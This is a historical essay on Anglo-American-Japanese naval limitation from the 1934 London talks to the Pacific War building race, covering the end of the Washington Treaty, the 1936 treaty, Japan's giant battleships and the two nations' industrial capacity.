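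Under the sloping line proposal, Japan would still declare its building plans, but no treaty would bind it to them. Its naval strength could rise only slightly towards Britain's until after 1942, when Britain would let it close the gap much faster. The middle course had offered Japan equality in principle while keeping roughly the old ratio in ships. The sloping line would also have let Japan gradually approach real equality with Britain.

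Hall writes that the British and the Japanese both knew Washington would reject any increase in Japan's ratio, even after 1942, and that the British did not tell the Americans about the offer. The Americans learned on 11 December that Britain and Japan were discussing programmes for 1937–42, so Britain presumably concealed only the increase that would follow.

### The programmes for 1937–42

Matsudaira and Yamamoto discussed the technical details with the British in December, stressing that they had no instructions to do so and were not committing their government. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, the talks produced a tentative building schedule, which Admiral Chatfield and Yamamoto described to Standley. The percentages in the table are calculated from its figures.

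| New ships, 1937–42 | Britain | Japan | Japan as % of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 | 33 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 | – |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 131,000 | 60,000 | 46 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 37,500 | 60,000 | 160 |
| Submarines (tons) | 17,500 | 60,000 | 343 |

These figures are somewhat uncertain because neither the State Department's summaries nor Hall's account of the December talks gives them. The summaries do confirm that Britain and Japan discussed programmes for those years as a possible basis for a treaty. The database does not identify its source, but it quotes Standley in the first person, so the figures may come from his own record.

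If the figures are right, Britain had come close to its aim of preserving the old proportions. At 35,000 tons for each capital ship and 27,000 for each carrier, the normal maximums under the Washington Treaty, Britain would have built 450,000 tons and Japan 250,000, or about 56 percent as much. With the 25,000-ton battleships that Britain preferred, Japan's share would have been 59 percent. Both percentages are close to the 60 percent of a 5:3 ratio, although no single class had that ratio.

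The distribution differed greatly from that of the earlier treaties. Britain and Japan would have built almost the same total tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, 186,000 tons for Britain and 180,000 for Japan. Most of Britain's advantage was in capital ships and carriers, which Japan called offensive, while Japan had the advantage in destroyers and submarines, which it called defensive. Each navy would have got much of what it most wanted. Britain could start replacing its old battleships and build cruisers to protect its trade, and Japan could build the ships it needed to wear down an approaching fleet.

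Japan's submarine figure was the most troublesome. Sixty thousand tons of new boats was more than the entire 52,700-ton force that the London Treaty allowed. If Japan also kept a full force of old boats, it would have 112,700 tons. The Japanese had told the British in October that they would insist on up to 120,000 tons if battleships remained, so the tentative programme was not necessarily a concession. The schedule covered only new construction, and without rules for scrapping old ships, nobody could work out the size of the fleets in 1942.

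The programme also depended on what the United States would build, because a large American programme would have made two Japanese capital ships look inadequate. A British official told Ray Atherton of the American embassy about the talks on 11 December and asked for the American programme for the same years. Washington replied the next day that it was unwilling to discuss its programme.

Standley was a little more forthcoming in private. He refused to predict American policy after Japan gave notice, but told Chatfield that the American programme "very nearly matched" the one Chatfield had shown him. The British and American plans may therefore have been compatible. Japan would still have had to accept the American figures, and the Americans a large increase in the submarines that threatened their route across the Pacific.

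### The adjournment of 19 December

By early December Davis had the impression that the Japanese no longer expected an agreement at these talks. They might consider a temporary arrangement for the two years before the Washington Treaty ended, and negotiate further later. On 3 December Hull instructed him to treat notice from Japan as a reason for adjournment, not just a recess. Davis told the Japanese on 5 December that the Americans would consider the talks over once Japan gave notice.

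The British wanted to settle the basis for another meeting before the delegations went home. Hull objected that this was inconsistent with the American position, and on 13 December Davis warned MacDonald of the risk of letting Japan think talks could simply continue after it gave notice. Once the discussions were clearly getting nowhere, the British agreed to close them officially before the notice arrived. The Poverty Bay Herald's *To Be Adjourned* (1934) reported that Simon, Davis, Standley and Matsudaira were believed to have discussed the adjournment while playing golf at Walton Heath on Saturday, 15 December.

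On 19 December the three delegations met together for the first and only time. They agreed to adjourn and issued a communiqué, which Papers Past's *Hope Not Abandoned* prints in part. In it they said they hoped the preparatory work would justify another meeting "as soon as an opportune moment arrives". Britain would take the initiative in calling one, but the governments set no date. Meanwhile, they would communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels.

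### Authority to agree

None of the three delegations could conclude a treaty on these terms. Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility even for the Japanese figures in the tentative schedule. Any agreement would also have needed approval in Tokyo, where the navy had already rejected a binding commitment to a smaller fleet. Davis and Standley could not officially discuss revising the limits. The British ministers had more freedom to make offers but did not want an agreement that would damage relations with the United States.

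Several large questions also remained open. The governments had not agreed on how high the common upper limit would be or whether it would be more than symbolic. Japan had not said whether it would declare a programme publicly, and the British had dropped their demand for a binding one without getting a commitment in return. The governments also had not agreed on a text covering the non-aggression pact or the size of new ships.

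Hall calls the middle course "the pursuit of a mirage". He thinks Britain followed it because it was the middle ground within the cabinet, and that Britain had no means of persuading or coercing Japan. He is right that no deal was ready to sign. But the tentative programmes suggest that British and Japanese experts were closer to agreement on ships than their governments were on principle, at least for the first six years. Yamamoto, who in October had insisted on equal rights regardless of geography, was willing to discuss a schedule in which Britain built three times as many capital ships as Japan. He had no authority to do so, and Hall thinks the Japanese were mainly buying time and trying to avoid ill feeling before they gave notice.

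Yamamoto kept talking with the Americans after the adjournment. He had got to know Standley mostly by playing bridge, and on 28 December Davis reported that the two admirals had discussed technical aspects of the naval question. The Americans thought Yamamoto was sounding them out on his own initiative. He seemed to have in mind a plan that the Japanese government might present to extend the limits on certain classes of ship for a further period.

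Tokyo had also replied to the delegates' request for instructions on some technical questions. The Waikato Times reported that Chatfield and Craigie discussed the reply with Yamamoto that day, and that the American delegates were to leave for home on the 29th. Ambassador Saito delivered Japan's notice in Washington on the 29th.

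## From Japan's notice to the end of the limits, 1934–38

When Saito delivered the notice on 29 December, he also gave Hull a paper recording that none of the other signatories had accepted Japan's proposal that they end the Washington Treaty jointly. Joint notice would have made no legal difference, but it would have spared Japan the blame for ending the treaty.

France was the most likely country to join Japan in giving notice. The treaty allowed it only a third of Britain's capital ship tonnage, and no more than Italy's. Shortly before Christmas, a news ticker at the Paris stock exchange carried a report that France might end the treaty on its own. Straus, in *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*, called the report entirely unfounded. Pierre Laval, the foreign minister, and François Piétri, the navy minister, had only told parliamentary committees that Japan's notice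 would leave France free to decide on building and ratios. Straus also heard indirectly that American correspondents thought France was happy that Japan had "pulled its chestnuts out of the fire". If Japan acted alone, France could escape its limit without blame, so it had little reason to sign a joint notice. Italy also declined, though its reasons are less clear.

On 19 December 1934, the day the London talks adjourned, Japan's Privy Council approved giving notice to end the Washington Treaty, according to JACAR's *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934), a record in Japan's national archives. The council advised the Emperor on treaties. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that senior naval officers joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons, bases and colleagues abroad, including Yamamoto.

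Japan's formal notice was one sentence long. In the text printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German survey of treaties, Japan gave notice under Article XXIII and said the treaty would "accordingly cease to be in force after the 31st December, 1936". Hirota kept his justifications out of the notice. According to the State Department, he had meant Saito to deliver the contents of a second paper orally. Hull replied only with a brief acknowledgement and a press statement. Davis had advised similar restraint from London the day before, pointing out that Japan had a legal right to give notice but had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty in China.

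Because Japan gave notice in the last days of 1934, the treaty ended on the earliest possible date, the same day the 1930 treaty was due to expire. If Japan had waited to give notice until it left the London conference on 15 January 1936, the ratio in battleships and carriers, the 35,000-ton limit and the freeze on Pacific bases would all have lasted until January 1938. The five powers also had to meet within a year of the notice, and did so with twenty days to spare.

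### Germany's 35 percent

Before that conference met, Britain made a separate naval agreement with Germany, which had never been part of the Washington system. The agreement of 18 June 1935 let the German fleet grow to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's. At the British treaty limits, that was about 421,000 tons, nearly four times what the Treaty of Versailles had allowed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the London conference was less important to Britain because the British had fallback plans, including their separate treaties in Europe.

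The agreement set an openly unequal ratio between the British and German fleets, and Germany accepted it less than six months after Japan had given notice to end its own unequal ratio. But it made the rest of the old system harder to renew. If Britain used its full allowance of 525,000 tons of capital ships, Germany could have 183,750 tons, while the Washington Treaty allowed France 175,000. France would have risked having a smaller battle fleet than Germany's if it renewed that limit.

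The percentage also linked naval building in Europe to building in the Pacific. For every 100,000 tons Britain added to its fleet against Japan, Germany could add 35,000, which would give France a reason to build more. Britain therefore wanted Germany included in any replacement for the Washington Treaty. France resented the idea because the agreement had released Germany from part of the Versailles settlement.

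### The walkout of 15 January 1936

The conference opened on 9 December 1935, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Expectations were low. Roosevelt sent Davis and Standley instead of cabinet members, and Stanley Baldwin, who had succeeded MacDonald as prime minister, did not take part as MacDonald had in 1930.

Papers Past's *Impasse Reached* reports that the main committee spent five of its first ten meetings on Japan's plan for a common upper limit. The other delegations also wanted to discuss limits on the size of ships and a system for sharing their building plans in advance. They had moved on to other questions in the second week of January when the Japanese asked to present their plan again.

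By then the Americans wanted a decision. According to the State Department, Hull suggested on 7 January getting Japan to state clearly whether it would agree to anything else if the others rejected the common upper limit. Some British Foreign Office officials were in less of a hurry, but Anthony Eden, the new Foreign Secretary, agreed with the Americans. The Japanese were alarmed when he told them that Britain was ready to decide the question. France and Italy had more or less agreed to join in rejecting Japan's plan.

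The naval correspondent of The Times summarised Admiral Nagano's instructions as "no rupture but no concession", according to Papers Past's *The Naval Conference*. He took this to mean that Nagano should keep demanding the common upper limit without pressing for a decision. The summary fits what Hirota told Grew on 13 January, that he had won a contest with the navy, which wanted the delegation to leave at once. Grew thought the two ministries disagreed about tactics, not aims. The Foreign Ministry mainly wanted to avoid blame for a complete break.

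Nagano's delegation now asked to discuss other subjects before parity, but the British refused on 14 January. Britain and the United States therefore share responsibility for the timing of the walkout, since Japan's diplomats would have let the conference continue without settling parity. The two governments probably did not lose an agreement by forcing the issue, because over the next two years Japan rejected limits on individual ships and an exchange of building plans, the two main things the others had wanted it to stay and discuss.

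Nagano presented his case for the last time on the afternoon of 15 January. Britain and the United States rejected it for the reasons they had given since 1934, and no other delegation supported it. Japan then announced that it was leaving. Papers Past's *Naval Limitation* reports that the next day Viscount Monsell, who was chairing, presented a letter in which the Japanese delegation said it could no longer usefully take part.

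Nagai Matsuzo, Nagano's fellow delegate, said that Japan wished to leave in the friendliest spirit. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan Withdraws* (1936) reports that a Japanese spokesman denied that his country meant to build up to the British and American level or would start a race, though he said that American building up to the treaty limits caused uneasiness in Japan. The other delegations were somewhat relieved. The Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval race!", but the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement", as the U.S. Naval Institute notes.

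American officials disagreed about what the walkout meant. Senator Key Pittman had reportedly said that further efforts at naval limitation were futile and that Japan had left to start a naval race. Davis disputed both points. Hornbeck, at the Far Eastern division, wrote a memorandum disagreeing with Davis.

### The treaty of 25 March 1936

Roosevelt still wanted limits on total tonnage. On 20 January the State Department told Davis that the president favoured an agreement within the existing totals, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them. This proved impossible. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told a Senate committee that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios. France and Italy had declined to end the Washington Treaty but, like Japan, were unwilling to renew it.

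European questions took up most of the remaining two months. The British told the French that a naval agreement was essential to Britain and that Germany had to be part of it. Before agreeing, the French wanted an understanding about what Britain would do if Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. In mid-February the French offered to initial a treaty that would take effect only after the powers had settled certain political questions, and Davis replied that the United States could not sign on those terms. Italy, which was fighting a war in Abyssinia, said it could not sign for the time being. Its delegates told the Americans that their reasons were political but that they would publicly call them technical. German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March, but Britain decided to go ahead with the naval agreement anyway.

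The United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed the treaty on 25 March. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, restricted only individual ships and set no limit on the number of ships or total tonnage a navy could have.

| Type of new ship | Old maximum | Maximum under the 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington power had not agreed to 14 by 1 April 1937) |
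| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, with some exceptions | 23,000 tons |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
| Submarine | 2,000 tons, with three exceptions per navy | 2,000 tons |

The parties also agreed not to start any capital ship between 10,000 and 17,500 tons before 1943. Together with the cruiser limit, this barred them from starting any large gun-armed ship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. Otherwise, a navy could have built a ship powerful enough to sink any new cruiser and fast enough to escape most battleships.

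The wording on guns was a compromise. According to the State Department, the Americans had proposed a 16-inch limit that would fall to 14 if all the Washington powers agreed. The British preferred a 14-inch limit that would return to 16 if a major power stayed out. Both had the same practical effect, but the British version made the smaller gun the rule and put the responsibility for a larger one on any power that refused.

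The treaty replaced limits on numbers with rules about sharing information. In the first four months of each year, every government had to send the others its building programme, listing the number of ships of each type and their largest guns. It could not lay a keel until at least four months after supplying the ship's displacement, dimensions, horsepower, speed, armament and number of aircraft. If it then changed the design in any important way, the four months began again. This gave rivals time to respond before construction started, but they had to rely on what each government told them because the treaty provided for no inspection.

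The treaty was to run until the end of 1942 and had several safeguard clauses:

- Article 24 allowed a party at war to suspend any of its obligations.
- Article 25, the main escalator clause, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine that broke the size limits. Any party could then notify the others of the departure it wanted. All of them had to consult, and after three months each could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.
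- Article 26 covered other changes of circumstance. It let a government depart from the programme it had announced for that year, but not from the limits on size.
- Article 6 had a separate provision for cruisers. A party that felt threatened by another country's cruiser building could go back to ships of 10,000 tons.

Japan could therefore raise the limits for everyone by building a single oversized battleship, and the treaty did not require it to tell anyone about the ship.

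The new treaty did not mention the relative size of fleets, so Davis and Eden kept one part of the old ratio by privately exchanging notes affirming that the British and American navies would remain equal. Roosevelt thought the notes need not be public.

### What expired on 31 December 1936

The limits on smaller warships began to weaken before they expired. On 15 July 1936 Britain invoked the escalator clause of the 1930 treaty to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, which put it 27 percent over its limit for that class. The United States announced that it would use the same right, and later decided to keep 19,000 tons of its own under another article. On 31 August Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines.

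The submarines alarmed the British. The Americans objected that Britain's action on destroyers gave Japan no right to extra submarines unless Japan itself invoked the clause. Japan eventually did so on 28 December, three days before the treaty lapsed and left Japan free of every limit. It gave notice that it was retaining 15,598 tons of submarines above its limit of 52,700, an excess of about 30 percent. In the same week, Britain kept extra cruisers, Japan answered by keeping an old cruiser, and the United States claimed proportionate increases in cruisers and submarines.

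The table separates the rules that ended that year from those that continued or had replacements.

| Rule | After 31 December 1936 |
|---|---|
| 5:5:3 ratio in capital ships and its equivalent in carriers | Expired |
| Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Expired |
| Ban on starting new capital ships | Expired |
| Freeze on bases in the western Pacific | Expired |
| Limits on the size and guns of individual ships | Old limits expired; the 1936 treaty replaced them for its own parties from July 1937 |
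| Rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships | Continued, and still bound Japan |
| German fleet at 35 percent of the British | Continued |

In September 1936 Britain tried to save the freeze on bases by proposing to renew Article XIX in a form that would let governments modernise and extend their existing defences. Officials from the US State, War and Navy Departments discussed the proposal on 16 September and decided against it. On 25 September the United States told Britain why it would not join Britain and Japan in a renewal. Japan still valued the freeze, but it no longer had a naval ratio to offer in exchange.

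The 1930 treaty set no end date for its rules on submarine warfare, so they remained in force after its limits on fleets expired. They required a submarine, like a surface warship, to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, unless it resisted or refused to stop. The signatories, including Japan, confirmed the rules in a separate document in November 1936.

For almost seven months in 1937, no general treaty limited the size of battleships. The 1936 treaty was supposed to come into force on 1 January, the day after the old treaties ended, but all the signatories had to ratify it first, and France held back until it knew the outcome of Britain's naval talks with Germany. A protocol called for the signatories to tell each other about ships they laid down in the meantime, but only until 1 July.

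### The 14-inch gun

Japan told Britain in July 1936 that it did not intend to join the new treaty under existing conditions. The British did not regard this as a refusal of the 14-inch limit, because Japan could accept that limit without signing the treaty, and they had until 1 April 1937 to find out whether it would.

In December Grew reported that Nagano, by then navy minister, had told party representatives that the new building programme did not aim at parity in numbers and that the navy would keep its construction plans secret. Nagano thought publishing them would weaken Japan's defence and drag the country into a ruinous competition. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo suspected another reason for the secrecy. They thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons with guns of 16 inches or more. If such ships made existing battleships obsolete, Japan could match its rivals in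 quality without matching them in numbers. The British ambassador told Grew in confidence that his government had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns.

In January 1937 the British formally put the question to Japan. According to the U.S. State Department, they planned to tell Tokyo that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had all agreed to a 14-inch limit on guns, apart from two Soviet ships. Japan would have to decide whether to be the only country opposed. The British also planned to ask Japan not to do anything that would make others invoke the escalator clause and so "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

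Japan first answered that it opposed qualitative limits without quantitative ones, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. Matsudaira had said much the same in November 1934. Yet Japan had rejected every limit on numbers that the other powers would accept.

Hansard (1937), the record of debates in the British Parliament, dates Japan's final refusal to 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline. The maximum gun calibre rose to 16 inches. When a member of Parliament suggested that the treaty was now practically worthless, Eden said he "would not at all assume that".

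The Americans tried once more in June, when they had begun two battleships and needed to choose their guns. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, Hull asked all the Washington powers whether they would keep to 14-inch guns anyway. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan had decided to refuse, and that its navy was no more willing than in March to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

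### Secrecy and the rise to 45,000 tons

The 35,000-ton limit lasted fifteen months longer than the 14-inch gun limit. By early 1938 Japan was reported to be building or planning capital ships of 43,000 tons, and members of Parliament asked the government about them (Hansard 1938). On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances about its capital ships and cruisers. Britain also offered to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns. On 12 February Japan declined to provide the information and turned down the talks (Hansard 1938).

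Two days earlier a Japanese spokesman named Noda had said that disclosure would in effect bind Japan to limits on ship size, while silence would give other countries a pretext to expand, according to a report in Papers Past. He added that Japan still wanted a common upper limit and would probably join a conference on that basis. Naval circles in Tokyo called the three governments' request a diplomatic blunder that had hardened the attitude of more moderate officers, according to *Details Refused* in Papers Past. Officials in Washington regarded the refusal as a direct challenge to an unlimited building race.

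The refusal also created a legal problem. Article 25 required that a ship outside the limits had at least been authorised, and nobody could prove that Japan had authorised one. At a meeting in London around the start of March, the French representative, Roger Cambon, said his government had been unable to establish with certainty that such a ship existed or was authorised. He asked Britain and the United States to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect France, which would have to face larger battleships in Europe. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes the discussion.

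The Japanese ambassador called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would make an increase unnecessary. The British told him that Japan would have to state that it had no ships outside the limits, built, building or planned, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and give due warning of any change. He asked whether Japan would receive the same information in return and whether the figures would become public. The British saw no objection to an exchange and said that they could keep the figures secret. This was close to the voluntary declaration that Simon had suggested in 1934. The British did not expect the approach to lead to anything, and it did not. They were right to suspect that Japan was exceeding the limits, since it had begun a battleship of more than 60,000 tons the previous November.

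After about three months of talks, and without proof, the three governments signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the maximum size of a capital ship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain did not intend to build anything above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that the other European navies would do the same.

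Britain and Germany signed a matching protocol that day, which left the 35 percent ratio unchanged. The escalator clause had worked as its drafters intended, since the powers that used it notified each other, consulted and agreed on a new common limit instead of abandoning limits. But it could not restrain Japan, which had caused the increase. Italy accepted the protocol to the 1936 treaty on 2 December 1938, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938), which left Japan the only one of the five Washington powers outside it.

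## The building race after the limits lapsed, 1937–41

Japan's designers had been working since 1934 on a battleship far larger than the 45,000-ton limit of 1938. Chihaya Masataka, a former Japanese naval officer, described the work in essays printed in *The Pacific War Papers* (Goldstein and Dillon, 2004). In 1934 the Naval General Staff in Tokyo asked for a battleship with 18-inch guns. That same year, Japan's delegates in London classed battleships as offensive and asked for drastic limits on them.

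### Ships too wide for the Panama Canal

The designers studied more than twenty versions and chose one in July 1936. They soon discovered serious faults in its diesel engines, and in November they changed to steam turbines. This design work did not break the Washington Treaty, which limited the ships a navy built or acquired. Navypedia dates Japan's decision to ignore the limits to 1934, but the navy did not lay the first keel until November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed.

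The first two ships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, belonged to the navy's third replenishment programme, which began in 1937. The programme also included two large aircraft carriers, which joined the fleet in August and September 1941. The British naval journalist Hector Bywater, in *Japanese Navy*, called the programme the largest amount of naval construction Japan had voted since 1920–21. By Chihaya's figures, *Yamato* displaced 69,100 tons on trials. That is roughly 64,000 tons in standard displacement, nearly twice the old maximum.

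Chihaya attributes *Yamato*'s size to Japan's weakness in numbers. The planners saw "little hope" of leading a race to build battleships, so they wanted guns that could hit American ships before those ships could fire back. They also thought the Panama Canal would limit the American response. By their figures the canal was 33.3 metres wide, and *Yamato* was 38.9. They calculated that an American ship narrow enough for the canal could carry about ten 18-inch guns, but would weigh 63,000 tons and make less than 23 knots, against 27 for *Yamato*. A wider ship would have to sail round South America to move between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

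Lanchester's equations give an idea of how much better the Japanese ships had to be. If each Japanese ship destroys enemy ships at q times the American rate, the fleets are even when

q = (A/J)².

To match the American fleet with 60 percent as many ships, Japan would have needed ships 2.8 times as effective. With 50 percent, they would have had to be four times as effective, and with 30 percent, eleven times. A few very powerful ships could make up for a moderate shortage of numbers, but not for the shortage Japan was heading towards.

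The canal theory was also plainly weak because the United States had the resources to keep some ships in one ocean. In 1940 it ordered five battleships too wide for the existing locks, though it cancelled them during the war. Japan struggled to build even its own few giant battleships. For *Musashi* alone it needed a new dry dock at Sasebo, a floating crane that could lift more than 300 tons, and a special transport ship to carry the gun turrets from Kure to Nagasaki. *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and *Musashi* the following August. The navy turned a third ship into a carrier and abandoned a fourth.

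Japan hid the size of *Yamato*'s guns so well that the American Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Naval Ordnance* (1943) still listed them as 16-inch. The secrecy might have given Japan the advantage of surprise in a battle, but it also meant that the guns' true size could not deter the Americans.

The end of the limits also let Japan improve smaller ships. According to *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, Japan fitted two cruisers of the 1934 programme with 8-inch guns during construction. The London Treaty had not allowed Japan any more cruisers with guns of that size. Chihaya's list includes five submarine and seaplane tenders, completed between 1934 and 1940, that later became carriers.

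A fourth programme followed in 1939, with 80 warships and 75 naval air groups at a cost of 1.6 billion yen, according to Surf Wiki's *4th Naval Armaments Supplement Programme*. New ships in the 1934 programme had cost about 432 million yen. Prices had risen and the later figure includes aircraft, so the real increase was less than fourfold, but still very large for a country fighting in China. The outbreak of that war had itself accelerated naval construction, according to a guide to the Japanese military monographs on ibiblio.

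### American and British building

Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and three more later that year. It kept to the 14-inch guns of the 1936 treaty because waiting to see what Japan did would have delayed construction. Most of this new fleet was for use against Germany, with which Britain was at war from September 1939. At the end of November 1941, the Japanese navy estimated that Britain's Asiatic fleet had one battleship, four light cruisers, four destroyers and fifteen submarines. The Admiralty had feared this division of its forces when it rejected parity for Japan.

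The United States spent the first years of the race catching up. A U.S. Senate document on the navy records that Roosevelt's relief money of 1933 paid for 32 vessels, most of them replacements, and the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 allowed building only up to the treaty limits. Congress first went well beyond those limits in May 1938, ten months after Japan went to war in China, when the Naval Act raised the authorised fleet by about a fifth.

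Germany's defeat of France in 1940 led to a far larger increase. Congress added 167,000 tons in June and passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act in July. In a wartime report reproduced in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, the US Navy put the expansion at about 70 percent of its combat tonnage and explained that the country had to consider "the possible disappearance of British sea power". The table compares the two main acts with the tonnage the treaties had allowed.

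| Class | Treaty allowance (tons) | Added by the 1938 act | Added by the July 1940 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 105,000 | 385,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 68,754 | 420,000 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 38,000 | 250,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 13,658 | 70,000 |
| Total | 1,186,200 | 265,412 | 1,325,000 |

The July act alone authorised more tonnage than the treaties had allowed the entire US fleet, and about 1.7 times Japan's total allowance. Congress had often authorised ships without funding them, but this time it provided the money. On 7 December 1941 the US Navy had 343 warships in commission and another 344 under construction.

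### Japanese strength as a share of American

Histories often say that Japan had about 70 percent of American naval strength in 1941 and expected to fall to 30 percent. Both figures are in ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, one of the monographs former Japanese officers prepared during the occupation. The table lists them beside the earlier ratios.

| Date | Japan as % of the United States | What the figure counts |
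|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits for 1936 | 64 | Permitted tonnage in all limited classes (60 percent in capital ships and carriers) |
| Around 1934 | 75–86 | Japan's full allowance, against American tonnage as Grew estimated it |
| December 1941 | 70 | All vessels the two navies had, by Japanese estimate |
| December 1941 | 75 | Vessels fit for action, by Japanese estimate |
| 1943 | About 50 | Japanese forecast, on the most optimistic view |
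| 1944 | 30 or less | Japanese forecast, on the most optimistic view |

The figures for 1934 are the roughest. The lower one includes the ships of Roosevelt's 1933 programme as if they were already complete, so the ratio of ships in service was probably closer to the higher one. The figures are not all calculated on the same basis, so the fall from the 1934 range to 70 percent is approximate. But Japan's position almost certainly worsened before the war began, even though its navy was growing.

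The estimates for 1941 cover the two navies as a whole, wherever their ships were. To raise the ratio from 70 percent to 75, the Japanese left out 14 obsolete ships of their own, totalling about 60,000 tons, and assumed that the Americans had many more useless vessels. If the American fleet was about 1.4 million tons, they must have written off roughly 170,000 tons of it. They could not have known that figure precisely.

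In the Pacific, Japan was much stronger than either percentage suggests. Its navy believed the US Pacific Fleet had 11 battleships, 5 carriers and 16 heavy cruisers, but the fleet actually had 9 battleships and 3 carriers. Japan had 10 battleships, at least 8 carriers and 18 heavy cruisers. The United States had to keep part of its navy in the Atlantic, so Japan went to war with roughly the equality in the Pacific that it had demanded in 1934, and with the 70 percent overall that its officers had wanted since before 1921.

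The forecasts for 1943 and 1944 warrant some caution. Goldstein and Dillon explain that the Japanese forces destroyed huge numbers of documents at the end of the war, and that officers reconstructed events partly from memory. Men who had watched the American fleet arrive in 1944 may have remembered their predictions as more accurate than they were. However, the monograph gives the building rates behind the forecasts, so the two can be checked against each other.

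Let J and A be the two fleets at the end of 1941, and j and a the tonnage each country adds in a year. After t years, without losses, Japan's share is

r = (J + jt) / (A + at).

As the years pass, the starting fleets matter less, and the ratio of the Japanese fleet to the American, r, approaches j/a, the ratio of their building rates. The Japanese navy thought that building 200,000 tons a year would be difficult and that 300,000 was the most Japan could manage. It put American capacity at well over three times Japan's, or five to six times if the Americans converted merchant ships and used mass production. In an example where Japan builds 200,000 tons a year, an American fleet of 1.4 million tons and a Japanese one of 980,000 give a starting ratio of 0.7.

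| American building rate | Japan's share, end of 1943 | End of 1944 | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times Japan's | 53% | 49% | 33% |
| 6 times Japan's | 36% | 32% | 17% |

The forecast of 50 percent in 1943 matches the slower American rate, and the forecast of 30 percent in 1944 matches the faster one. That is reasonable if the planners expected American production to speed up. It also means Japan would have kept falling further behind after 1944.

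### Steel, shipyards and money

In 1940 the United States made about 60 million tonnes of steel and Japan just under 7 million, a little more than a ninth as much. The treaties had allowed Japan three-fifths as much capital-ship tonnage as the United States. With so much less steel, Japan could keep that ratio only if the United States chose not to build or was prevented from building.

The 1.6 billion yen for Japan's 1939 programme was worth roughly $400 million at the exchange rate of the time. The US Navy first asked Congress for about $4 billion for the two-ocean expansion, ten times as much. Exchange rates are a poor guide to what a yen bought in a Japanese shipyard, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

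In 1939 American and Japanese yards built similar tonnages of merchant ships, about 376,000 and 320,000 tons respectively. H. P. Willmott notes in *The Influence and Meaning of the Pacific War in Global History* that the United States had completed just two dry-cargo merchant ships between 1922 and 1937. But it had the steel, the engineering industry and the unemployed workers to build many more. In 1943 it launched over 11 million tons, against Japan's 769,000.

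Japan had less spare shipbuilding capacity than the United States. According to *Towards the Dismantling of Japan's Military Industrial Complex*, naval orders were already important to the growth of its private yards in the early and mid-1930s. Its merchant output fell by about a third between 1939 and 1941, probably partly because warships were taking up steel and building berths. Willmott counts six tasks that American yards could do at once, including building and repairing warships, escorts and merchant ships, and judges that Japanese yards could manage no more than two.

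The gap in aircraft was wider still. The Japanese navy expected to get 4,000 planes in 1942, against an American output of 47,900, and 12,000 in 1944, against more than 100,000. It did not count Japanese army planes because their crews were not trained to fight over the sea. Even after allowing for the planes America would send elsewhere, it thought the United States could replace aircraft losses seven to eight times as fast as Japan could.

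### Whom the ratio had restrained

Officers of the Treaty faction continued to hold Kato Tomosaburo's view that the ratio was worth having because it limited American shipbuilding. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Prime Minister Hamaguchi similarly warned in 1930 that a failure in London could start an arms race Japan could not win. At Geneva in 1927, the American admiral Hilary Jones had threatened the Japanese with a race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

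The figures for 1941–44 support Kato's view. The treaties would have kept Japan at 64 percent however rich the United States was, but in an open race Japan was heading for half that share or less. Time wrote during the war, in *Battle of the Pacific*, that Japan had finished its fleet on a ratio set by its ability to compete industrially instead of by treaty.

The Fleet faction could have answered that the Americans needed no restraining for most of the treaties' life. Andrade supports this, since he thinks Congress was unlikely ever to have paid for the huge battleship programme of 1916. He also thinks Japan would probably have built well past the 5:3 ratio without a treaty. In his view, the London Treaty benefited the United States because it held Britain and Japan in place while leaving the Americans room to expand their fleet.

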